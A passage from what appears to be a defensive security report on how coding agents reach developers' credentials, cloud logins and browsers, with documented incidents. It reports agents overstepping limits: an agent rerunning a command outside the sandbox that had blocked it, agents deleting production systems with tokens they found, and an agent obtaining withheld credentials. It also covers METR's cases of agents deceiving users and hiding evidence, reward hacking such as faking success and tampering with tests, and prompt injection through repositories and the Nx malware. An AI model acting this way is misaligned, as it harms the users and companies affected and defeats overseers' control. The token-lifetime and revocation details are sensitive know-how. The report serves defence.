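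Cursor's sandbox blocked the malicious command at first. The agent then reran it without the sandbox, although nothing on the page had told it to. A sandbox that the agent can switch off fails the earlier test for a meaningful limit. KIberblick reports that the attack's success depended on the model Cursor was using.

The Copilot flaw put passwords at risk because a malicious page could appear to be GitHub's login page. The agent received the same false address, so asking it to check the site wouldn't have helped. KIberblick recommends logging in only in a regular browser.

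Forever sells monitoring software for AI agents, so it benefits from publicity about their flaws, as KIberblick points out. Still, Cursor and GitHub fixed the problems in their products, and OpenAI acknowledged the one in Codex. Developers should update Cursor and Copilot. Until the makers of the other tools confirm a fix, developers should avoid opening pages from unfamiliar projects in those tools' built-in browsers. A regular browser restricts a local page much more tightly.

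### Separate profiles, fresh browsers and remote browsers

The simplest way to keep an agent out of a developer's everyday browser sessions is to give it a separate profile, which has its own cookies, history and extensions. If the agent needs to test an administration page, the developer can log in to only a test account in that profile. The profile protects the developer's other sessions from an agent that works only through the browser window or extension it was given.

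Profiles tend to accumulate logins, though. The developer may sign in to another service to save time, or turn on synchronisation and bring over saved passwords. Profiles also belong to the same user account, so the operating system doesn't stop a program that can read one profile from reading the others.

A fresh browser starts empty for each task and deletes its data at the end, so data does not accumulate between tasks. Automated testing tools commonly work this way, and it is a good default for previewing pages or reading public documentation. If a test needs a login, a script can supply a temporary account. An empty browser can still reach services that control access by network location instead of a password, such as an internal company page or a test server on the same laptop.

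Neither arrangement stops an agent with an unrestricted shell from targeting the everyday browser. To prevent that, the developer has to run the agent under a separate account or in a sandbox that blocks access to the browser's data, its memory and any debugging connection.

A remote browser runs on another machine, and the agent controls it over the network. A malicious page that breaks out of the browser reaches that machine's files instead of the laptop's. This is the strongest of these arrangements against attacks from web pages, provided the remote machine holds nothing valuable and has no route into the company's network. However, the browser can't open a test server on the laptop unless the developer sets up a connection back to the laptop, and that connection may expose more than the server.

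Once a developer logs in to an account in a browser the agent controls, the agent can do the same things there whether the browser is local or remote. If the developer logs in to the company's code host in a remote browser, the agent can act on the company's code. The remote browser's provider may also store the session cookie, and the agent usually connects to the browser with an access key that is itself a bearer token. For most coding work, a fresh browser with a test account is enough, and developers can do the occasional task that needs a real account themselves.

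## Cloud and source-hosting command-line tools

Developers also manage servers and code with command-line tools from cloud providers and code hosts. These tools usually log in through the browser and then keep their own credentials, which still work after the developer closes the browser. On the example laptop, the agent can use one of these tools to change the company's servers.

### How a command-line login works

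The login for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is typical. The developer starts it in the terminal, and the tool opens a page in the browser. According to AWS, a developer who is already logged in there can continue with that session. The browser then passes a one-time code to the tool, which exchanges it for temporary credentials, which authorise each request, and a refresh token. According to *login*, AWS's manual page for the command, the tool automatically uses the refresh token to replace expired credentials for as long as the token is valid. The tool saves the credentials and the refresh token on the laptop so that the developer doesn't have to log in again for every command.

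Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure work in much the same way, but use a bearer token, called an access token, instead of AWS's temporary credentials. Access tokens are short-lived because the tool sends them to many services, any of which could leak one. The refresh token goes only to the login service, so it can last longer. This reasoning applies to tokens sent over a network, but a program that can copy the access token from a laptop can normally copy the refresh token too.

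GitHub's command-line tool uses a single token. According to GitHub's *gh auth login*, the tool saves the token in the operating system's credential store, or in plain text if it can't find a working store.

The command-line tool for Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many servers, has no login of its own. It authenticates with a certificate, a fixed token or a helper program, often the cloud provider's tool. With a helper, access to the servers usually lasts as long as the cloud login. A certificate can be riskier because Kubernetes has no built-in way to revoke a single certificate before it expires.

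A compromised agent can use all of these logins without finding a token, because it can run the command-line tool, which supplies the credentials. Copying a token isn't much harder. Google Cloud's *Best practices for protecting developer credentials* notes that developers sometimes need to see their own tokens while debugging, and that an attacker on the machine can also use the functions that display them.

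### How long the access lasts

AWS also offers companies a sign-in portal, IAM Identity Center, through which employees take on roles (sets of permissions) in the company's accounts. A portal session lasts 8 hours by default (AWS, *User interactive sessions*) and can last up to 90 days (AWS, *Understanding authentication sessions in IAM Identity Center*). The other lifetimes in the table come from the providers' documentation, including Microsoft's *Configurable token lifetimes* and GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*.

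| Login | How long one credential lasts | When the developer must log in again |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, browser login | 15 minutes | After 12 hours at most |
| AWS, company portal | 1 hour by default, 12 at most | After 8 hours by default, 90 days at most |
| Google Cloud | 60 minutes by default | After 16 hours by default for newer customers; possibly never for those from before 2023 |
| Azure | 60 to 90 minutes, or up to 28 hours for some tools | After 90 days without use |
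| GitHub | The same token throughout | After a year without use |

Suppose the developer logs in at 9 a.m. and a compromised agent copies credentials to an attacker's computer at 10 a.m. The developer stops the agent at 10:30 but does not revoke any credentials.

If the agent copied only the current access credential, the attacker loses access by 10:15 with the AWS browser login, by 11:00 with Google Cloud's default, and by 11:30 with an ordinary Azure token. Stopping the agent doesn't change any of these times.

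If the agent copied the refresh token and whatever the tool stores with it, the attacker can keep getting new credentials until 9 p.m. at the latest with AWS, and until about 1 a.m. the next day with Google Cloud's 16-hour session. Azure has no fixed cutoff, because each use of the refresh token returns a new one valid for another 90 days. The copied GitHub token also has no fixed expiration date.

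If the agent had only used the login on the laptop without copying anything, stopping it at 10:30 would have ended its access, except through any new keys or accounts it had created.

The developer may not notice that someone else is using a copy of their refresh token. According to Microsoft's *Refresh tokens*, Azure's login service doesn't revoke an old refresh token when a tool exchanges it for a new one, so the developer's copy and the attacker's can both keep working. GitHub Apps, a type of integration that outside tools can use, work differently. According to GitHub's *Refreshing user access tokens*, their expiring access tokens last eight hours and their refresh tokens last six months, and using a refresh token cancels both that token and the old access token. If the attacker renews first, the developer's tool stops working, which can alert them to the problem.

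Some developers keep a service account key, a credential Google Cloud issues for programs instead of people, on their laptop. Google Cloud warns that these keys have no second factor, session limit or automatic expiry, so the time limits above don't apply to an attacker who copies one.

### Revoking the access

Revocation often takes effect later than an administrator might expect. When an employee signs out of AWS's portal, or an administrator deletes the employee's account, any active role session continues until it expires, up to 12 hours later. AWS designed it this way so that long jobs wouldn't stop unexpectedly. In AWS's example, an employee takes on a role at 8 a.m., an administrator revokes their login at 9 a.m., and the employee still has access until 8 p.m. To end access sooner, the administrator has to add a rule that denies the employee's requests. AWS checks the rule each time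 the employee makes a request.

Azure has a shorter gap. Revoking a user's sessions affects only refresh tokens, so an attacker can keep using an access token for up to 90 minutes, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). Microsoft's remedy is continuous access evaluation, in which services cancel tokens almost immediately after events such as an account being disabled. Because these tokens can be cancelled early, they are allowed to last up to 28 hours. But Microsoft doesn't require tools to request them, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). An attacker with a stolen refresh token could presumably use it to request an ordinary access token instead.

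If the developer logged in without a password, for example with a security key, changing the password leaves the refresh token valid, according to Microsoft's list of which events revoke which tokens. The developer or an administrator has to revoke the tokens explicitly.

### Whose name is in the log

Cloud providers keep detailed logs, but these identify only the account, not the program or person using it. Google Cloud warns that requests made with a stolen token appear under the developer's name, which makes malicious activity hard to pick out.

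Sample log entries published by AWS include the role, the user's session name, the time, the network address and the name of the tool. If an agent runs the developer's usual tool on the developer's laptop, all of these details are consistent with the developer's own use. A company can also attach a source identity to each session, which AWS recommends because it persists when the user switches roles and nobody can change it during a session. The source identity links a request to the right person, but it can't be used to tell whether the person or the agent made it.

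Misuse of a token is easier to notice when the attacker has copied it to another machine, because the requests may come from an unfamiliar country or tool. Google Cloud offers alerts for both, but an agent that uses the token from the developer's laptop triggers neither.

The harness's record of the commands it ran can help separate the agent's actions from the developer's. But after a compromise, that record is weak evidence if the agent could edit it under the developer's account.

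### Harm to other people

If a compromised agent deleted every file on the example laptop, the developer could recover most of the work from the company's code host. But with the cloud login, the agent could reach the servers that the company's customers use, and often the customers' data.

An agent can reach almost as much through the source-hosting login as through a cloud login. GitHub's tool requires a token with permission for every repository the developer can access, including private ones. Many companies have a build service that automatically tests and releases whatever developers merge, so an agent that can merge code can change what runs on the company's servers without a cloud login.

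A compromised agent that can publish software packages can also harm people who install them. Developers who maintain open-source packages upload new versions to a registry such as npm, for JavaScript, or PyPI, for Python. If the agent can publish under a maintainer's name, its malicious version looks like a genuine release, and other people's computers may install it automatically. The malicious package may then find the publishing token of someone who installs it and use the token to publish malicious versions of that person's packages too. The registry can withdraw a malicious version, but copies that people have already installed stay on their computers.

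Both registries support trusted publishing, so developers don't need to keep a publishing token on a laptop. The project's build service proves its identity to the registry and gets a short-lived credential for the release. A compromised agent then has to get its change through the build service, so trusted publishing works best if the project requires a second person to approve releases.

### Tokens of the AI tools

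A coding agent that uses an online model also needs a login for that model. Someone who copies this login can at least run the model at the developer's expense. They may also be able to read past sessions, which can contain source code and secrets, and use any outside services the developer has connected. These logins can outlast the cloud logins on the same computer. For instance, AWS lets developers stay logged in to Kiro, its coding agent, for up to 90 days, independently of their other sessions.

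In March 2026, the security company BeyondTrust disclosed a flaw in OpenAI's Codex that exposed such a login. Codex can run tasks in containers on OpenAI's servers as well as on the developer's own machine. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026), each container downloads the project from GitHub using a short-lived GitHub token. While Codex was setting up the container, text in the name of the project's branch (a parallel version of the code) could run as a command. BeyondTrust's researchers used this ordinary software flaw to extract the token, without having to persuade the model of anything.

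The token could have given an attacker access to private code, including many repositories at companies that had granted Codex broad permissions. Anyone able to create a branch in a shared project could have targeted everyone who used Codex on it. The token expired quickly, but according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise*, the researchers automated the attack so that an attacker could have used the token before it expired.

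The login that Codex stores on a developer's computer could also give an attacker access to GitHub tokens that had never been stored there. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Codex flaw let attackers steal GitHub access tokens through command injection* reports that an attacker who had copied the login could retrieve the developer's past tasks from OpenAI's servers and find GitHub tokens in the containers' logs.

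BeyondTrust reported the flaw on December 16, 2025, and OpenAI released a first fix a week later, according to Hackread's *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal GitHub Tokens*. By the end of January, OpenAI had strengthened the handling of commands and reduced what the tokens could do. It also shortened their lifetime and limited their exposure inside the containers. The specific attack no longer works. The thefts described were the researchers' own tests, which show that the attack was possible but not that criminals used it.

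### The PocketOS database

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, without any attacker being involved. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.

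PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account of what happened. The agent found a long-lived Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. It had decided, without being told to delete anything, that deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

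The token had far more authority than its purpose required. In a passage quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the company had created it to add and remove web domains and had no idea it could delete production data. Crane blamed Railway for giving no warning, and Abdelwahab largely concedes this. Railway offered tokens limited to a single project, but its token-creation page didn't make that option obvious, and PocketOS ended up with a token that covered its whole account.

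Crane said Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data, so they disappeared with it, but Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate copies off site in case of disaster. Railway did recover the data, although Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway had initially suggested to Crane that it couldn't. Crane's alarm was therefore reasonable at the time, but the case is not an example of permanent data loss.

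Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but deletions requested by a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to those too. The delay would have protected PocketOS whatever the agent's reasons were, and the agent couldn't have turned it off from the laptop.

### Limits on the provider's side

The cloud provider and the code host check every request on their own servers. These checks meet the earlier test for a meaningful limit even when the agent controls the whole laptop, provided its credentials don't let it change the rules on those servers.

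The best first step is to give the agent a separate identity, so the company can set different permissions for it and see its requests in the logs. For scripts, Microsoft's *Authenticate to Azure using Azure CLI* recommends a service principal, an identity for a program, with only the permissions it needs, and this suits an agent too. But a separate identity achieves little if the agent can also use the developer's login, so the agent has to run somewhere that login isn't available. A separate identity can also increase the risk if the developer sets it up with a key that never expires. Short-lived tokens are safer, whether the agent holds them or a broker keeps them away from it.

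Narrow permissions limit the damage when all other protections fail. A token that could only edit domains could not have deleted PocketOS's database. But narrow permissions take effort to set up and sometimes break things. GitHub, for example, cautions that its command-line tool can behave confusingly with a token limited to certain repositories. Developers under time pressure tend to choose a broad token, so the provider's default matters a great deal.

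Short sessions help mainly against copied tokens. Google lets administrators require a new Google Cloud login every 1 to 24 hours, optionally with a security key. This limits what a thief can do later from another computer, but an agent still on the laptop can wait for the next login. According to Insinuator, Microsoft found that very short token lifetimes "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks".

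Some controls tie a login to a network or device. Google Cloud can reject requests from outside a company's network, and Microsoft can require refresh tokens bound to one device. These controls are strong protection against an attacker who copies credentials and uses them elsewhere, but like device-bound cookies, they don't stop an agent that sends requests from the developer's laptop.

Requiring a second person's approval is the most direct limit on destructive operations. Amazon adopted this requirement after an incident in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times described the incident as a 13-hour AWS outage caused by Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Amazon replied that the interruption was brief, affected only a cost-tracking tool in one region, and resulted from user error. It also called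 the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

In The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*, an AWS spokesperson said that the engineer involved had a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon's point that any tool could have misused such a role is fair, but the agent's decision may still have mattered, since permission to delete something doesn't by itself cause a deletion. Defenders would take similar measures whether they blamed the role or the agent. Amazon's measures included mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

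Such a review works only if the agent can't approve its own request. If the developer can approve it in a browser on the same laptop, an agent that controls the browser may be able to as well. The approval should come from another person or require a touch on a security key, and the agent's role shouldn't include permission to change the approval rule. Since approving every command would be tiresome, companies can require approval for only a few operations, such as deleting production data, creating new credentials and publishing releases.

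Delayed deletion needs no reviewer and hardly slows ordinary work, so providers have little reason not to make it the default. It protects only against destruction, though. A company can restore a deleted database within 48 hours, but it can't take back customer records an agent has sent to someone else.

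## Documented attacks and incidents on developer machines

Of the cases in this section, only attacks on real victims are evidence that criminals target coding agents. They also show which resources criminals think are worth taking. Demonstrations by researchers, such as BeyondTrust's theft of GitHub tokens from Codex, prove that an attack can work, usually on a machine and a task that the researchers chose. Cases in which an agent oversteps its task, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database, show what can go wrong without an attacker. It is hard to estimate from any of these cases how likely a particular developer is to be harmed.

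### The Nx packages

On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, on the npm registry. Nx had about four million downloads a week, and many projects include it indirectly through other packages. According to Docker, each malicious version contained a script that ran automatically as soon as installation finished, on both developers' machines and build servers.

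The script quit on Windows. On Macs and Linux machines it searched for credentials, as malware of this type has done for years. It also looked for installed copies of Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI or Amazon Q, and started any it found with approval prompts turned off. It then instructed the agent in plain English to search the developer's files for names that suggested keys or cryptocurrency wallets, and to record where they were. It also told the agent not to seek administrator rights, which Docker interprets as a way to avoid a sudden password prompt that might have alerted the developer.

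The malware uploaded what it collected to public repositories, which it created under the victim's GitHub account using a login already on the machine. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public, exposing secrets that had never been on the infected computers. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 different stolen secrets in 1,079 repositories, and more than 1,100 of the secrets still worked when it checked.

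The harm was serious, but the count doesn't separate the secrets the script found from those the agents found, so it is unclear how much the agents contributed. Docker describes the agents as doing the searching and the malware as doing the stealing, but it also reports that the script searched the usual places itself. The script would probably have taken many of the same secrets from a machine with no agent on it.

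Permission prompts protect a developer who starts an agent and watches it. They couldn't have helped here because the malware started the agent and chose its settings. Docker, which sells a sandbox for coding agents, argues that an agent inside one would have found nothing to list. This is true if the developer also installed Nx inside the sandbox. If they installed it from an ordinary terminal, the script would have run outside the sandbox, where it could read the credentials and start its own unconfined copy of the agent.

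A check on the packages' origin would have stopped this attack earlier. The attackers uploaded the packages directly to npm without provenance, a signed record of the build service and source code that a package came from. A developer whose installer accepted only Nx versions with provenance would never have run the script. But *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports that a criminal group Google calls UNC6780 takes tokens from the memory of machines that build software for GitHub projects, and can use them to publish tampered packages that pass automated trust checks.

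### The tampered Claude Code extension

On October 29, 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace served malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says that at most 5,000 users may have received one. The attacker had replaced the extension in the cache from which Cursor serves downloads, and had not broken into Anthropic. The marketplace that supplies Cursor contained no malicious copies, and Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that Microsoft found none in its own marketplace.

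The intrusion began with an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it. Cursor says Fireworks exposed the key. An attacker used it to copy records of past coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, which Cursor had kept for training models. A few records contained working credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these to get into some of Cursor's internal services, where the data included another credential that gave access to the cache.

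Coding agents therefore helped cause this incident while working as intended. An agent that opens a settings file to find the name of a password setting will usually see the password too. The password then becomes part of the session record and goes wherever the record goes. Docker describes the same process as a way for secrets to end up in published code, and cites GitGuardian's finding that AI-assisted code leaks secrets at about twice the rate for GitHub as a whole. That comparison doesn't prove that agents cause the extra leaks, since people who use them may also differ in experience or in what they build. But the Cursor case is a good reason to keep real credentials where an agent can't read them, even if the agent is trustworthy. Sessions in Cursor's Privacy Mode were not among the exposed records.

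According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the malicious extension collected details such as the computer's name, the developer's email address for code changes and the names of environment variables. It also added the attacker's SSH key to the keys that the computer accepts, then tried to turn on remote login and open a connection to the attacker's server. On most machines the attacker couldn't have logged in, because turning on remote login requires administrator rights, which Cursor normally lacks, and the malicious code contained errors.

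The figure of 5,000 is an upper limit on downloads, not the number of computers the attacker controlled. Cursor still advised affected users to replace their credentials, and warned that the malware's scripts keep running after the extension is removed. Its first notice named one version of the extension and Cursor later added a second, so anyone who checked only for the first may have missed the other.

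If Cursor had required a valid signature from Anthropic on the extension, replacing the cached copy would not have been enough. Cursor says it has since rebuilt the marketplace, added scanning for secrets in its stored data, and restricted the places its credentials work from when its suppliers allow it.

The limit on administrator rights helped because this attacker wanted permanent access. It would not have stopped an extension from copying the developer's tokens and sending them elsewhere.

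### Stealers that collect AI logins

Infostealers copy tokens and send them off. In October 2026, the security company Symantec reported that new versions of the Aoki infostealer had begun collecting logins for AI coding tools. Earlier versions took data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers. The new ones also take tokens and session data for Claude, Codex, Cursor, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and others, along with AWS credentials, according to *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026).

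Symantec compares a stolen AI key to a stolen payment card because a thief can sell it or run up charges on it. But the key may also give access to the services connected to the AI tool. Symantec doesn't know who operates Aoki, but infers from its focus on cryptocurrency that they want money.

A week later, Boero (2026) reported in *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s'intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* that Check Point Research had identified a stealer called Aokigahara, which also targets AI sessions, cloud access and developers' secrets. Its name and targets resemble Aoki's, so the two may be related and it would be unwise to count them as separate threats. In *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*, Rubín examined the collection rules of several recent stealers and found that they now cover data kept by AI tools, including MCP settings and prompt histories. Prompt histories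 can contain passwords for the same reason that Cursor's session records did.

The Aoki findings concern what the malware can take, and Coker doesn't give the number of victims. There is better evidence of harm in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026), which reports that Anthropic began locking people out of their Claude accounts in August because infostealers had compromised their login sessions. Google found that UNC6780 collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

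The stealer reads the coding agent's login like any other file belonging to the user, so the attack works even if the agent never misbehaves. A developer can limit the loss by connecting fewer services to the AI tool and by logging out of all sessions after an infection.

### The 0DIN demonstration

Researchers have demonstrated attacks on agents that still have no known victims. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports that 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, demonstrated one against Claude Code. The demonstration showed that a code repository that looks clean can expose an agent to prompt injection, which could give an attacker control of the machine and its credentials.

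The finding means that a developer who takes the natural precaution of reading through an unfamiliar project first may see nothing wrong. It doesn't show how often such an attack would work on another machine, with a different model or a developer who was paying attention. Forever Security's tests of built-in browsers have the same limitation.

### METR's catalogue of overstepping agents

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR began collecting the cases for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a review in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

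Eighteen of the cases come from METR's own tests of what models can do. METR judged more than 100 solutions in those tests to be cheating and, after a quick review, picked the ones that looked most interesting. Another 24 come from public documents, which METR had an AI agent search. Of these, 21 were in Anthropic's system cards and three in an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

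Nearly half the list comes from Anthropic's publications, and 13 cases concern a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. This probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes, so the list is a poor basis for ranking companies. METR also warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or never noticed.

METR scores each case on two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by using resources it was not meant to have. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or "discouraging investigation of falsehoods" (METR, *June 2026 progress report*, 2026). Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent did something that could have fooled the user even if they had looked more closely.

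The worst cases were nearly as severe as what an agent would need to do to set up a small unauthorised deployment, in which agents run without their operators' permission. METR thinks keeping one running against a determined effort to shut it down would take abilities well beyond those it had observed.

The scores are less precise than they look. METR sorted the cases into four levels of severity, then had Claude Opus 4.7 place each one within its level, even though seven of the cases are about that model. The descriptions of what happened deserve more weight than small differences in score.

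No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. The cases involved agents from early 2026, and routine monitoring may not catch later ones. In October, METR wrote that AIs were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that the tools for observing them should count as "security-critical infrastructure". On a developer's machine, this means sending the agent's logs somewhere the agent can't edit them.

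### The dataset of 3,607 complaints

The collection at rewardhacking.org is much larger than METR's short list but not as well documented. *Your AIs don't do what you want* explains that the collection was a search for reward hacking, defined broadly as a model doing what scored well in training instead of what its user wanted. This definition covers agents that fake success and agents that override a safeguard to finish a task. The examples range from disabling a failing test to getting around permission settings and deleting everything on a computer. The paper treats the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face as an extreme case of reward hacking.

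Vaughan, in *3,607 Reasons to Review Your Codex CLI Configuration*, describes how the dataset works. Its reports come from GitHub issues, Hacker News, LessWrong and X, and cover January 2025 to June 2026. A language model sorted them into 14 categories. One report can belong to several, so the shares add up to more than 100%. These are the five largest:

| Category | Reports | Share | What the agent did |
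|---|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 1,566 | 43.4% | Finished the task and also did things nobody had authorised |
| Other misalignment | 1,555 | 43.1% | Departed from the user's intention in some other way |
| Destructive actions | 622 | 17.2% | Deleted, overwrote or corrupted files, data or servers |
| Sycophancy | 328 | 9.1% | Agreed with a mistake, or tried to please instead of being correct |
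| Unauthorised access | 237 | 6.6% | Used credentials, secrets or systems outside its task |

Smaller categories include test tampering, at 1.2%, and hidden backdoors, at 0.4%. Most incidents did little harm. The classifier rated 40.7% as negligible, 38.1% as minor and recoverable, 17.1% as hard to recover from, and 3.4% as severe or irreversible.

The dataset doesn't show how often agent sessions end badly, because it has no count of the sessions in which nothing happened. Nobody checked that each report was genuine, and the reports mix coding agents with other kinds, such as research and browsing agents.

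People are more likely to post about dramatic failures, which probably inflates the share of serious harm. They can also only report failures they notice. A developer will notice a missing folder but may never find out that an agent read a token it didn't need. The 6.6% for unauthorised access, the category most relevant to this report, could therefore be too low relative to the rest. According to Vaughan, this category includes agents that read stored secrets, opened browsers' credential stores and listed SSH keys.

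Vaughan argues that the patterns are too consistent to dismiss, and that they match other research. So many similar complaints do make it very likely that these failures occur. But the consistency doesn't make the shares reliable, since the same sort of people post on all four sites. The shares are also harder to interpret because the second-largest category is a catch-all.

The paper describing the dataset attributes both kinds of behaviour to training. It argues that agents fake success because training rewarded passing tests and scoring well with a model that imitates human judgement, which isn't the same as doing the job. It says they override safeguards because training rewarded finishing a task more than respecting its limits. Anthropic found that some of its own training tasks had rewarded guessing at credentials, which fits the second explanation. Still, a user's complaint seldom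 contains enough information to establish why a model acted as it did, and some of the 3,607 complaints may be misunderstandings.

### The cases compared

The table adds three incidents from earlier in the year in which agents overstepped with no attacker.

| Case | Entry route | Resource reached | Confirmed harm | Control that would have mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | Malicious package | Stored credentials, GitHub login, installed agents | 2,349 secrets stolen; private code made public | Provenance checks; installing packages away from real credentials |
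| Cursor marketplace, October 2026 | Replaced extension | Computer details, SSH settings | Attacker's key added; no confirmed remote login | Checking the extension maker's signature |
| Aoki and similar stealers, 2026 | Malware under the user's account | AI, browser and cloud logins | Claude sessions stolen by infostealers, not specifically Aoki | Tokens bound to the device; fewer connected services |
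| 0DIN demonstration, 2026 | Clean-looking repository | Control of the machine; credentials at risk | None, as this was a test | Opening unfamiliar projects away from real credentials |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Agent lacked a credential | Other programs' memory | Withheld credentials obtained inside Anthropic | A separate account for the agent |
| Codex and Docker, May 2026 | System refused administrator rights | Container service | Protected file changed, by the developer's account | Removing access to the privileged service |
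| PocketOS, April 2026 | Agent tried to fix an unrelated problem | Cloud provider's token | Production database deleted, later recovered | A narrower token; delayed deletion |

The evidence of attacks is strongest for stored credentials and cloud logins, and much thinner for other resources. Anthropic has confirmed that an agent read other programs' memory, but this happened on Anthropic's own systems. UNC6780 also reads memory, but it uses ordinary malware on build machines. According to Vaughan, METR's cases include attempts to access the macOS keychain. Infostealers routinely take browser sessions, but the evidence that agents do so consists of demonstrations and unverified complaints.

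There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a compromised coding agent taking a password from the clipboard, recording a developer's screen, or misusing a key held in an SSH agent or security chip. There also appears to be no confirmed case of one tricking a privileged program through D-Bus, XPC or a Windows named pipe. The Codex case comes closest, but the only source is one developer's post, and Docker's service did only what it was designed to do.

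These gaps are weak evidence of safety. A program that reads the clipboard usually leaves no trace for the developer to find, and an investigator who sees a signature made with the developer's key has little reason to suspect the agent. Agents also may not have needed these resources so far because easier ones were available.

### Whether an agent adds anything to ordinary malware

A sceptic could argue from these incidents that the agent matters little. Ordinary malware running under the developer's account can read the same files, contact the same services and use the same logins. It is also faster, costs nothing per search and doesn't depend on a model that might refuse a request.

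Much of this is right. Infostealers stole the Claude sessions without help from an agent. The malicious extension in Cursor's marketplace was conventional malware under the name of an AI tool, and even the Nx script could search by itself. AI-written malware may not be much harder to stop than other malware. McBroom (2026) finds in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* that existing security software, which monitors how programs behave, stops AI-written code before it runs. McBroom's employer, Palo Alto Networks, sells such software, but the claim is plausible because malicious code has to do much the same things whether a person or an AI wrote it.

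First of all, an agent adds the ability to change its approach. Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* describes an intrusion in September 2026. The attackers began by typing commands by hand on a web server. They made spelling mistakes, and security software stopped every malicious program they tried to run. The next day they submitted long, faultless scripts for almost two hours, some with comments that read like a model's reasoning. Within minutes they were collecting credentials and moving on to other machines.

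Symantec infers the use of AI from the style of the commands. A more skilled colleague could have taken over instead, but that would explain the comments less well. The attackers also brought their own AI to a server, so this isn't a case of a victim's coding agent acting against its user. Still, the attack suggests why McBroom's finding may not be very reassuring. Security software is good at stopping a malicious program, but a coding agent, like these attackers on the second day, can work by giving commands to tools already on the machine. Symantec says it has investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May, most of them in September.

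A compromised coding agent is also harder to notice than ordinary malware, because developers expect an agent to open hundreds of files and run commands they don't recognise. Security software that raised an alarm each time would soon be switched off. UNC6780 already exploits this by hiding malicious files in the project folders that AI assistants use, where they blend in with developer "noise". The Nx attackers also exploited it by having a coding agent, a program familiar to developers, do the search. Their method should be detectable, though, because they started the agent from a package's installation script, which developers don't normally do.

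A compromised agent can also use the access that a developer has deliberately given it, such as a connection to the company's code host or permission to control a browser. An infostealer on its own would have to find these connections and work out how to use them. But malware can also start the agent and use the connections through it, which reduces the compromised agent's advantage.

The larger difference is that an attacker has to get malware onto a machine, whereas the agent is already there and may need only a misleading piece of text to cause trouble. Claude Mythos Preview and the agent at PocketOS did so without any such text, when a task turned out to be difficult.

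The sceptic is right about what a compromised agent can reach, but wrong about how likely it is to reach it. A scanner that recognises malicious files is useful against Aoki, but not when a genuine copy of Claude Code or Codex searches for a password, because there is no malicious file to detect. Limiting what programs can reach works in both cases, provided the limit covers both. If a developer confines only the agent, the package scripts and editor extensions through which the Nx and Cursor attacks entered can still use the whole account.

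## Approval prompts, sandboxes, separate accounts and containers

The simplest way to limit a coding agent is to require the developer's approval before it acts. A sandbox can restrict the agent's commands while they run, a separate user account can keep the agent out of the developer's session, and a container can give it its own set of files and programs. All of these run on the developer's existing operating system, but they differ greatly in how well they contain an agent that repeatedly tries to get around them.

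### Approval prompts

An approval prompt shows the developer a proposed action and waits for an answer. The harness enforces the prompt, so someone who takes over the harness can skip it. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, Claude Code checks its permission rules inside its own process before a tool runs, whereas the kernel enforces the sandbox.

An approval prompt can in principle protect any resource, since the developer can refuse any command, whether it reads the clipboard or deletes a file. But the developer sees only the text of the command, which may reveal little about what it does. Approving a test run, for example, also approves whatever code the tests contain, which the agent may have just written. Once approved, an unsandboxed command has all of the developer's access, including to memory, the clipboard, local services and stored credentials.

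A prompt also has to appear before the action it is meant to control. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three reported flaws that let code from a project run before Claude Code had asked whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the developer's answer before acting on the project's settings.

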